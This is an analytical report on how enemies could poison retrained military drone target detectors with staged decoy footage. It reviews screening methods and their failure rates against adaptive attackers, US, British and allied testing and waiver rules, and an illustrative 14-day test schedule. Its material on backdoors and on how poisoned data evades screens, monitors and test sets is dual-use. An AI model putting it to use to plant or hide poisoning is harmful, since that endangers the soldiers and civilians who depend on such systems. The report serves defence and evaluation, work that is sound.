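Reviewers may also fail to recognise poisoned frames. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content and correct labels. At that rate, reviewers would find only about 50 of the 360 poisoned frames in the example. They could do much better with decoys, because those attacks used changes designed to escape notice, whereas plywood may be visible from the right angle. Reviewers could also save time by grouping flagged frames by flight, since one decision about a decoy may apply to 60 frames.

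### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

A label-consistency check looks for labels that don't match the image or a model's predictions. In the simplest version, people review every box where a detector's prediction differs from the label. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a second network to flag errors more selectively. They deleted some boxes from correctly labelled images, changed the class of others and added boxes around nothing. The network learned to find these errors from the image, the altered labels and the detector's predictions.

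The method found 85% of the planted errors on VOC, and 42% of its warnings were right. On MS COCO, it found 76% of them, and 51% of its warnings were right. An older method, which flags labels that give the detector a large training error, found only 24% of the errors on VOC and 36% on MS COCO. The newer method's warnings were less accurate for real mistakes. In 200 randomly chosen images from each collection, 13 of 70 warnings were right on VOC and 35 of 85 on MS COCO.

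Developers can finish this kind of check within days. If a computer processes 20 frames a second, one pass takes about 17 minutes for a batch of 20,000 frames and about three days for 5 million. Training the second network adds time, but developers could reuse it for many batches.

The check would catch a careless or malicious annotator who labels ordinary tanks as trucks, but it is much weaker against decoys. If the annotator and the existing model both classify a plywood decoy as a tank, the prediction matches the wrong label and nobody is warned. If the annotator correctly labels a white-striped decoy "decoy" and the model predicts "tank", the reviewer will confirm the label and keep the frame, even if the enemy staged it.

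The best methods also failed to find up to 66% of the missing pedestrian labels in the street scenes, mainly because the detectors they use didn't detect those people either. In the same way, an annotator could miss a launcher under a net, and so could the model used to check the annotator's work.

### Looking inside a trained model

Some screening methods look for the effects of poisoning on a trial model. Developers train the model on the suspect data, inspect the result, remove the frames that look poisoned and train again. This requires at least one extra training run, which is feasible for a small detector when the retraining cycle lasts weeks.

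*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes two of the best-known methods, both of which use a model's activations, the numbers its inner layers produce for an image. Spectral signatures takes all the images with one label and finds the direction in which their activations vary most. Images that lie far along this direction are suspicious, because a trigger can produce activations unlike those of the rest of the class. Activation clustering reduces each image's activations to ten numbers and splits the class into two groups. If one group is much smaller, it may consist of the poisoned images.

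The split always produces two groups, even in clean data. To limit false alarms, the method treats a group as suspicious only if it holds at most 35% of the class. Images of real tanks with new paint could easily form such a group.

Results for classifiers vary widely. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that spectral signatures found less than half of the poisoned images in a large photograph collection and less than 30% in a set of traffic signs, while discarding 15% of the data. *RPP* tested activation clustering on handwritten digits with classes of unequal size. It caught 62% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. Another method wrongly flagged 84% of clean images at a ratio of 100 to 1, and the classes in combat footage could be just as uneven.

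*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistScan, which tests a whole object detector instead of single frames. A detector first produces many overlapping candidate boxes and then removes the duplicates. DistScan runs the detector on clean images and counts the candidate boxes in each class before this removal. In a clean model, these counts roughly follow each class's share of the training data, but backdoor training can shift them even when no trigger is present.

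DistScan correctly classified an average of 97% of 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models as clean or backdoored. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on those same models, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results. On another 360 models, with newer object detectors and BadDet attacks, its average AUROC was 0.87. An earlier method, ODSCAN, found none of the backdoored models in the first test because it looks for a trigger that changes one particular class into another.

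DistScan needs no extra training and only a few hundred clean images. It doesn't need the training images, just the number of objects in each class. A company on a closed platform such as Avengers Labs could therefore use it without seeing the footage, if the ministry supplied those numbers. However, the backdoors in the first test disrupted detection across the whole scene. A backdoor that affects only striped tanks might shift the counts too little to notice, and the developer would not know from a warning which frames to remove.

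### Tracing an error to its source

If drones began to ignore tanks with a white stripe, developers would want to know which training frames caused this. The most direct method is to remove one frame, retrain and see whether the error disappears. If training takes three hours, doing this for each of 20,000 frames would take almost seven years on one computer.

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). The calculation uses gradients, which measure how the model's error changes when its weights change. According to *Concept-TRAK* (2025), each query normally requires gradients for the whole training set. TRAK compresses these gradients so that developers can store and reuse them for later queries.

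The computing time can be modest for a small model. *Traceprop* (2026) reports that TRAK took 691 seconds on a graphics processor with a small two-class image set, using five saved versions of the model. But TRAK's estimates of the effect of removing data matched the real effect poorly, scoring 0.029 where 1 would be a perfect match. A detector trained on a large archive would take longer, though tracing a few errors within days seems feasible if developers search only recent batches. The bigger obstacle is that somebody must notice an error before anyone can trace it. *Traceprop* also reports that existing attribution tools don't connect to records of where the data came from, which would make a list of 40 suspicious frames much more useful if they showed that one flight recorded all of them.

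Comparing models trained with and without a whole source is slower but easier to interpret. A developer might leave out the Telegram clips, then one unit's footage, then another's. With 12 sources, this requires 12 models plus one trained on everything. Training each three times, to separate real differences from chance, would take 117 hours at three hours a run, which is just under five days on one computer or a little more than a day on four. This fits in a retraining cycle that lasts weeks, unless developers treat every flight as a separate source.

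Comparing models trained with and without a source can reveal poisoning only if the test images include the vehicles whose recognition the source affected. The result is also hard to interpret when the source contains the only footage of a new paint scheme, because the model trained without it will be worse at recognising that paint whether or not the footage is poisoned. If two units filmed the same decoys, leaving out either unit's footage may change little because the other's remains.

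### Starting from a few confirmed fakes

Many screening methods compare new data with a set of examples verified as clean. Han and colleagues cite tests of five such methods, all of which failed even when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of them perform worse than guessing. An army should therefore build its trusted set from images of vehicles it has inspected, such as captured vehicles on its own training ground, rather than from frames that merely look normal.

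Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, also uses examples that someone has confirmed as poisoned. It converts images into lists of numbers with a network trained on a different dataset, then checks whether each suspect image is more similar to the confirmed poisoned examples or to the clean ones. In tests on small photographs with clean-label attacks that used no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the data. Most of the effort goes into verifying the first examples, and they found that covering every class mattered more than verifying many clean images.

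Searching for frames similar to a known fake suits decoys better than searching for unusual frames does. If troops reach a field and find plywood tanks, developers could search the batch for similar frames within hours. It is unclear whether this would work on drone video, since the search might return every tank filmed in a similar field, including real ones.

### Attackers who know about the screen

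Published results probably overstate how well screens would work against an informed enemy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that researchers had almost never tested them against attackers who knew the defence. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on one of two simple image sets, handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They also rarely reported running time or memory use, so a developer often can't tell from a paper whether a method would fit in a retraining cycle.

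Every screen relies on some difference between poisoned and clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026) points out that attackers have repeatedly reduced such differences while keeping the harmful effect. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested defences for malware detectors that retrain on new files. The poisoned examples were valid program files that closely resembled normal ones, and most combinations of detector and defence hardly reduced the attack's success. Staged footage has a similar advantage because anyone who builds a decoy already tries to make it look real, so the enemy doesn't need to know which screen the developers use.

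Two unrelated checks are harder to defeat than one. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested defences for models that summarise text. Attackers who adapted to an influence-based filter reduced the share of poisoned examples it caught from 90% to 74%, but a separate test of the finished models still identified every poisoned model. For drone footage, the second check could use flight records or thermal images, since changing how a decoy looks on ordinary video would not defeat it.

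### Screens that remove the vehicles developers need

Several screening methods assume that good data is common and bad data is unusual. One method covered in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification* (2026) assumes that clean examples form dense clusters and treats outliers as probable errors. The first images of a new paint scheme are also outliers, and they are the reason for retraining. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering can remove a minority class from a dataset entirely. In Chen and colleagues' test with 5% bad images, about half of the false alarms were clean images that the model found hard to learn, although this share depended heavily on the threshold they set for "hard".

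*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) studied this problem with robots on construction sites. A software filter discarded images of workers when it could not reliably estimate the position of their joints. Four separate checks suggested that images of kneeling or bending workers passed the filter only 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as images of other workers. In simulated scenes, a YOLO detector's detection rate was also about 17 percentage points lower for workers in poses taken from the footage than for workers standing upright. The filter therefore removed some of the examples that a detector most needed. The researchers could not confirm the posture of every rejected worker, but they recommend auditing what a filter discards as well as what it keeps.

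Suppose the batch of 20,000 frames includes 1,000 of real trucks in new paint, and the screen flags 40% of them instead of 5%. Deleting every flagged frame would remove 400 of the 1,000. Sending them to reviewers instead raises the number of frames to check from 1,340 to 1,690 and the work from about 11 hours to 14. Keeping those frames is worth the extra three hours, provided the reviewers have some evidence that the trucks are real. Developers could also record how often the screen flags each type of vehicle and paint, which would reveal the problem before the next model fails to recognise the repainted trucks.

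Automatically deleting flagged images would also let the enemy use strange paint to keep footage of its trucks out of the training set. A pattern that reliably sets off the screen would keep working as camouflage after each update, because the model would never be trained on it.

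## Testing rules and the checks that fit in a cycle of weeks

No published screening method reliably removes staged scenes from a batch, so some enemy-influenced data will probably reach the training set. A force can next limit the damage after training, when it tests the new version and decides how widely to release it. Several official rules require tests when a system changes, but only some mention poisoning, and none sets a timetable for a model that changes every two weeks.

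### What US rules require when a model changes

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires "appropriate" testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds machine learning as its own example of a change that would send a weapon back for testing. The directive largely leaves the Pentagon's operational test office to decide which tests a change needs.

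The directive does not mention data poisoning, but it lists decoys, spoofing and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure. Before a system is fielded, officials must confirm that someone will monitor its data inputs. Testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. That ability would help an army correct a poisoned model, but it also shortens the time between the staging of a scene and the fielding of a model trained on it.

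The Department of Defense directive does not cover unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover a model that only searches reconnaissance video, even if that model proposed the labels used to train an attack drone. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object to a similar gap for software that recommends targets to commanders.

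Senior officials must reapprove an autonomous weapon only if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures have changed substantially since they approved it. A single fortnightly update would seldom change them that much, but 26 small updates over a year could, without any one of them prompting a review.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it also ordered yearly reviews. In mid-August the Pentagon's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 version, and as of early December, searches turn up no report of a new one. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so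 outsiders can't tell how it treats retrained models.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is more specific. It focuses on supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning. Test plans must also allow for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". "Inadvertent" could cover a decoy that the enemy built only to draw fire. The manual's definition of poisoning also includes tampering with test data.

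Several of its other requirements bear directly on updates:

- Testers keep an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data.
- Test plans state how often developers train the model and which tests must follow.
- Records show which version of the data produced which version of the model.
- Testers consider the effects of compressing the model.
- Test organisations support monitoring in the field and the ability to return to an earlier version.

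A team could test for poisoning every few months instead of in every cycle. Testers could add staged footage to a copy of the training data and see whether the developers' usual checks find it. The result would depend more on the checks than on any one model, so it would stay useful for several releases. The team could then use the 14-day cycle to test the new version.

The manual took effect in December 2024, and later policy may have replaced parts of it. The manual requires testing to keep pace with development but does not specify a method. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development, recommends involving testers early because each refinement of a model needs further evaluation. GAO, the congressional watchdog, has recommended iterative testing of weapons, including with digital twins, which are detailed computer copies of a system.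 The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part.

### Britain, weapons reviews and the allied data guidance

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to military AI from planning to use. It treats security as part of dependability and makes named officials responsible for the risks. Because it is a management directive, project teams still have to decide what evidence a retrained detector needs. A team could show secure servers and high recall without checking whether the enemy had staged the footage.

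Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Ukraine, Russia and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy directive requires legal reviews when it acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon. Article 36 doesn't mention software, and states have no agreed rule on how large an update must be before it needs a new review.

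This legal review concerns lawful use, including whether a weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians. Poisoning affects it only indirectly. If lawyers use test results to judge how often a drone confuses minivans with military trucks, and the test labels are wrong, their conclusion could be wrong too. A full review every two weeks is hardly practical, so lawyers could instead approve a range of permitted classes, places and error rates, and ask to see any update that falls outside it.

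The May 2025 guidance *AI Data Security*, issued by US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, addresses poisoning most directly. It covers risks from data suppliers, maliciously modified data and gradual changes in data. Its advice includes tracking where data comes from, using digital signatures to detect changes to files, and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. The guidance is not binding, and its signatures and checksums do not protect against staged scenes.

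Ukraine's public accounts cover approval in less detail than training. They describe the separate validation set with camouflaged vehicles but don't specify a minimum recall, who approves a new version, or whether an update to a fielded product must repeat the tests the original passed. Ukraine may be keeping such rules secret, since a published pass mark would help Russia estimate how well the drones work.

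### Authority to waive tests

The Pentagon is also under orders to move faster. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists test, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the strategy tells the board to eliminate. The strategy also states that "speed wins" and calls for measuring cycle time as a decisive variable, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* (2026). In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes barriers in testing as "operational risks".

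Directive 3000.09 and the test manual are department policies, so the board could probably waive at least the parts that do not repeat a statute. The directive's own waiver for urgent military need removes only the requirement for senior officials' approval and leaves the testing rules in place. U.S. law requires the Pentagon to report any waiver under the directive to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. A model on a 14-day cycle could go through two releases before the committees learned of the waiver. A waiver of the manual alone might not require a report.

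The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to be available within 30 days of public release. That target mainly concerns general-purpose models from AI companies, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon retrains drone detectors monthly. Testers face more general pressure. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office later dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee, but the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three by August 2026.

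Kane and Chaudhry found that a single authorisation to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. In that time, a model retrained every 14 days would go through 26 to 39 versions. They recommend quick, provisional security approval, with a separate test of whether the model works. This separation suits target recognition because an army could approve the secure training platform once, then spend its time each fortnight testing the new weights.

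In a letter about the directive's revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents. He was writing about autonomous weapons in general and cited no case of data poisoning.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded two programmes on attacks against AI. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), was announced in 2019. It supported research on defences and built shared tools for testing them. The Armory tool runs the same attacks against different defences so that researchers can compare the results, and it includes poisoning attacks on image classifiers. Another tool, APRICOT, tests evasion rather than poisoning, using about 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors.

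GARD made it easier to repeat a published attack, but an operational test would also have to include the people who choose and label the footage, because they would have to accept a staged scene before it could affect the model.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in 2025, is closer to such a test. It aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems as an enemy would, for AI on military ground vehicles and aircraft. Its planned methods include data poisoning, physical patches and stealing models. The programme description is evidence that DARPA considers these attacks worth testing, but it gives no success rates.

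Breaking Defense's earlier article *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* reported that Jennifer Swanson worried less about chatbots than about the "regular" AI that informs battlefield decisions. The Army had asked perhaps a hundred companies how to update such models quickly and securely, and they had no good answer. Swanson did not think the Army's data was poisoned at the time.

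A red team could test the whole process by staging scenes on a training ground for two weeks. Drone crews and annotators who did not know which scenes were staged would handle the footage as usual. The team could count how many staged frames remained after selection, labelling and screening, then test the finished model on real vehicles. A failure at one of these steps would show the army which step needs more people or evidence.

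### How a test can reward the wrong model

A held-out test set is little help in detecting contamination if it comes from the same front and the same annotators as the training data. Suppose it contains 500 vehicles labelled "tank", of which 100 are plywood decoys that the annotators mistook for tanks. Two models each find 360 of the 400 real tanks, but the first marks only 10 decoys as tanks and the second marks 90. The second model scores higher because it matches 450 of the 500 labels, while the first matches 370.

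| | Better model | Fooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Real tanks found | 360 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Decoys marked "tank" | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Recall according to the test | 74% | 90% |
| True precision on these vehicles | 97% | 80% |

The test would lead developers to release the fooled model. Hiding the test set from developers prevents them from tuning a model to it but doesn't correct the wrong labels. The Pentagon manual's rule against shared examples doesn't solve this either if it bars only shared images, because different images can show the same decoy.

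An army could film a more reliable test set on a training ground, using captured vehicles and its own decoys, as it would for the trusted set used in screening. When a new stripe appears at the front, soldiers could paint it on a captured truck and film the truck the next day. These images would be less realistic than combat footage, so developers should report results on staged and combat footage separately instead of averaging them.

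Even when the labels are correct, a backdoor can barely change the average score. If a test set has 1,000 real tanks and five carry the enemy's marking, a backdoor that makes the model miss an extra 40% of marked tanks adds only two misses, lowering recall from, say, 90.0% to 89.8%. Testing on a different sample of 1,000 tanks could easily move recall by a whole percentage point by chance. If the test set contained 100 marked tanks instead, the same backdoor would cause about 40 extra misses, which would be easy to notice.

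Developers don't know which marking to test, but they can try many. A program could add each of 200 stripes, crosses, nets and patches to each of 100 pictures of tanks. That makes 20,000 images, which the model could process in about 17 minutes. The list of markings should begin with every unusual one in the new batch of footage. The test would miss triggers that digital editing imitates badly and those that depend on the rest of the scene.

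### A 14-day schedule

The following illustrative schedule combines practices from the Pentagon manual, the allied guidance and the experiments described earlier. It is not any army's procedure, and its times are estimates. It assumes 20,000 candidate frames and five people who together work 40 hours a day on ten of the 14 days.

| Day | Check | Likely time | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
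| Before day 1 | Drone or ground station signs each video with its time, place and flight | Automatic | Files that someone alters later | Staged scenes, or a stolen signing key |
| 1 | Quotas per flight, place and source reduce the batch to 10,000 frames | A few hours | One decoy field or Telegram channel flooding the batch | Decoys spread over many places |
| 2–6 | Screening and labelling, with a second, independent label on 1,000 frames | About 150 staff hours | Pasted patterns, careless or dishonest labels | Decoys that fool both annotators |
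| 7 | Training and compression | Under a day | Failed training runs | Most poisoning |
| 8 | Sealed test set, training-ground images and added markings | One day | General loss of accuracy, some simple triggers | Triggers that nobody tries |
| 9 | Comparison with the previous version, class by class | One day | Damage to one type of vehicle | Faults that both versions share |
| 10–13 | Trial with a few units | Four days | Faults in ordinary use | A trigger the enemy hasn't used yet |
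| 14 | Wider release, with the old version ready | Hours on a server, longer on drones | – | – |
| After release | Monitoring and, if needed, rollback | Continuous | Repeated failures | A backdoor used once, in a single assault |

Quotas are easy to apply and should come first. If 400 staged frames came from two flights, a limit of 60 frames per flight would reduce them to 120. But if 12 crews had each filmed the same field on one flight, the limit would allow up to 720 frames, so developers also need a limit per place. To apply it, they need to know where each frame was filmed, which signed provenance data can show if nobody removes it before training. Both limits would also remove genuine footage of vehicles with new paint, but developers could make exceptions for vehicles that a strike or thermal image has confirmed.

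Labelling takes most of the staff time. At 45 seconds a frame, 10,000 frames take 125 hours, and the second labels take another 12.5. Reviewing frames that the automatic screen flagged takes much of the rest. The second annotator should not see the first label or the model's proposal.

Checking a random sample can reveal a problem even when most frames go unchecked. Suppose 40 of 10,000 frames have false labels, and a second annotator reviews a random 1,000 frames and notices half of the false labels among them. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the false labels come from a convincing decoy, the second annotator might notice only one in 50, and the chance falls to about 8%. After catching one, the team could check everything else from the same flight or original annotator.

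On day 9, someone needs to look at the images where the old and new versions differ, as well as compare their percentages. Suppose the test set has 40 launchers. The old version found 32 and the new one finds 28, because it lost six and gained two. With so few examples, that drop could be chance. But an engineer can look at those eight pictures in a few minutes and see whether, say, all six lost launchers stand under the same type of net. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that the old version already had, so developers should also keep a much older version and test against that.

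During the trial, the new model can run beside the old one without guiding any weapon, while the units record every object on which the two disagree. If the units fly over 200 known vehicles and recall has fallen from 90% to 80%, the new model should miss about 40 instead of 20. The units will learn almost nothing from the trial about a marking that the enemy is saving for later.

Monitoring can't rely only on the boxes a model draws, because a tank the model misses gets no box. After each release, people could review a random sample of frames from the raw video, without boxes. Checking 500 frames a week at 30 seconds each would take about four hours. This would find vehicles that the model regularly misses, although vehicles with rare markings might not appear in the sample.

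The team can overlap batches, with annotators labeling new footage while a few units try the latest version. This would allow a longer trial, or more time to confirm labels, without reducing the number of releases, but each release would be trained on older footage.

### Releasing an update when the old model is failing

Delaying an update also harms people. If Russian trucks appear in paint that the old model can't recognise, more of them get through each day that testing continues. The Department of Defense acknowledges this in Directive 3000.09, which states that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging targets. A commander might reasonably prefer an update with a few unknown faults to an old model with a large known fault.

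Whether to test an update in a trial before release depends partly on how fast units can return to the previous model. Suppose 50 newly striped trucks pass the drones each day, and the update would raise recall on them from 40% to 75%. Delaying release for a four-day trial would lose 70 detections. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the update has an ordinary fault that the trial would reveal and that would lower recall by 20 percentage points on 500 other vehicles a day. Releasing at once would lose an average of 10 detections for each day before rollback.

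With a two-day rollback, skipping the trial loses 20 detections on average and gains 70. With a 14-day rollback, it loses 140 and still gains 70. The loss equals the gain at seven days. These invented figures exclude wrongful strikes, which may matter far more than missed trucks, and weight every detection equally.

The calculation also omits backdoors, because the trial would seldom reveal one. The trial mostly protects against ordinary faults, which rollback can also limit. Quotas, second labels and tests with added markings are more likely to stop staged footage, so a team in a hurry should shorten the trial before dropping any of them.

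Rolling back a poisoned model works only if someone notices the fault in time, a clean version exists and the drones can receive it. An enemy that uses the marking that triggers the fault in a single assault may have finished before the first report arrives. If the staged footage entered the training data three releases ago, the previous version has the same fault. The last clean version may also be too old to recognise vehicles in their new paint.

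Where there is enough computing power, developers can run the old and new models together instead of switching completely. The system could keep every tank that either model detects and send disagreements to a person. A backdoor that makes the new model miss striped tanks would then fail as long as the old model still detected them. The system would also produce both models' false alarms, so this approach suits reconnaissance with human review better than a drone that attacks on its own. It gives no protection if both models learned from the same staged scene.

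### What human confirmation can catch

Requiring an operator to approve each target protects better against wrongful strikes than against backdoors that hide vehicles. The operator can reject a bus that the model has marked as a truck, but will not learn of a tank that the model failed to mark unless someone also watches the unmarked video. The operator may also accept a decoy that fooled the annotators, particularly when seeing it from the same angle.

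The time available to review each target also matters. Kane and Chaudhry cite a statement by Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for AI-assisted targeting, that it has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. One person reviewing that many without a break would have about 17 seconds for each, while 20 people working in parallel would have almost six minutes. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by a system called Lavender, though officers estimated that the system was wrong 10% of the time. Israel's military disputes parts of that account.

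People can add information when they have time and a separate view. In tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Maven, though Maven may have improved since then. A similar comparison could be a useful check on a retrained drone model. Testers could show people and the model the same pictures of vehicles with new markings, then investigate any marking that lowers the model's score much more than the people's.

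The 2003 Patriot accidents are an example of confirmation without independent evidence. Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the mostly automatic system had conditioned operators to trust it, and they had no way to question its sensor data when its assumptions failed. The accidents did not involve poisoning, but an operator who sees only a box marked "tank" and a confidence score would be in a similar position.

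For a drone strike, useful confirmation would require a clear picture, enough time and some evidence that did not come from the model, such as a thermal image or a report from another crew. It would also require a working link to the drone, which jamming can break. An army could restrict a newly retrained model to drones with a working link for its first week. It could then allow the model to attack without a link only after people had reviewed its early results.
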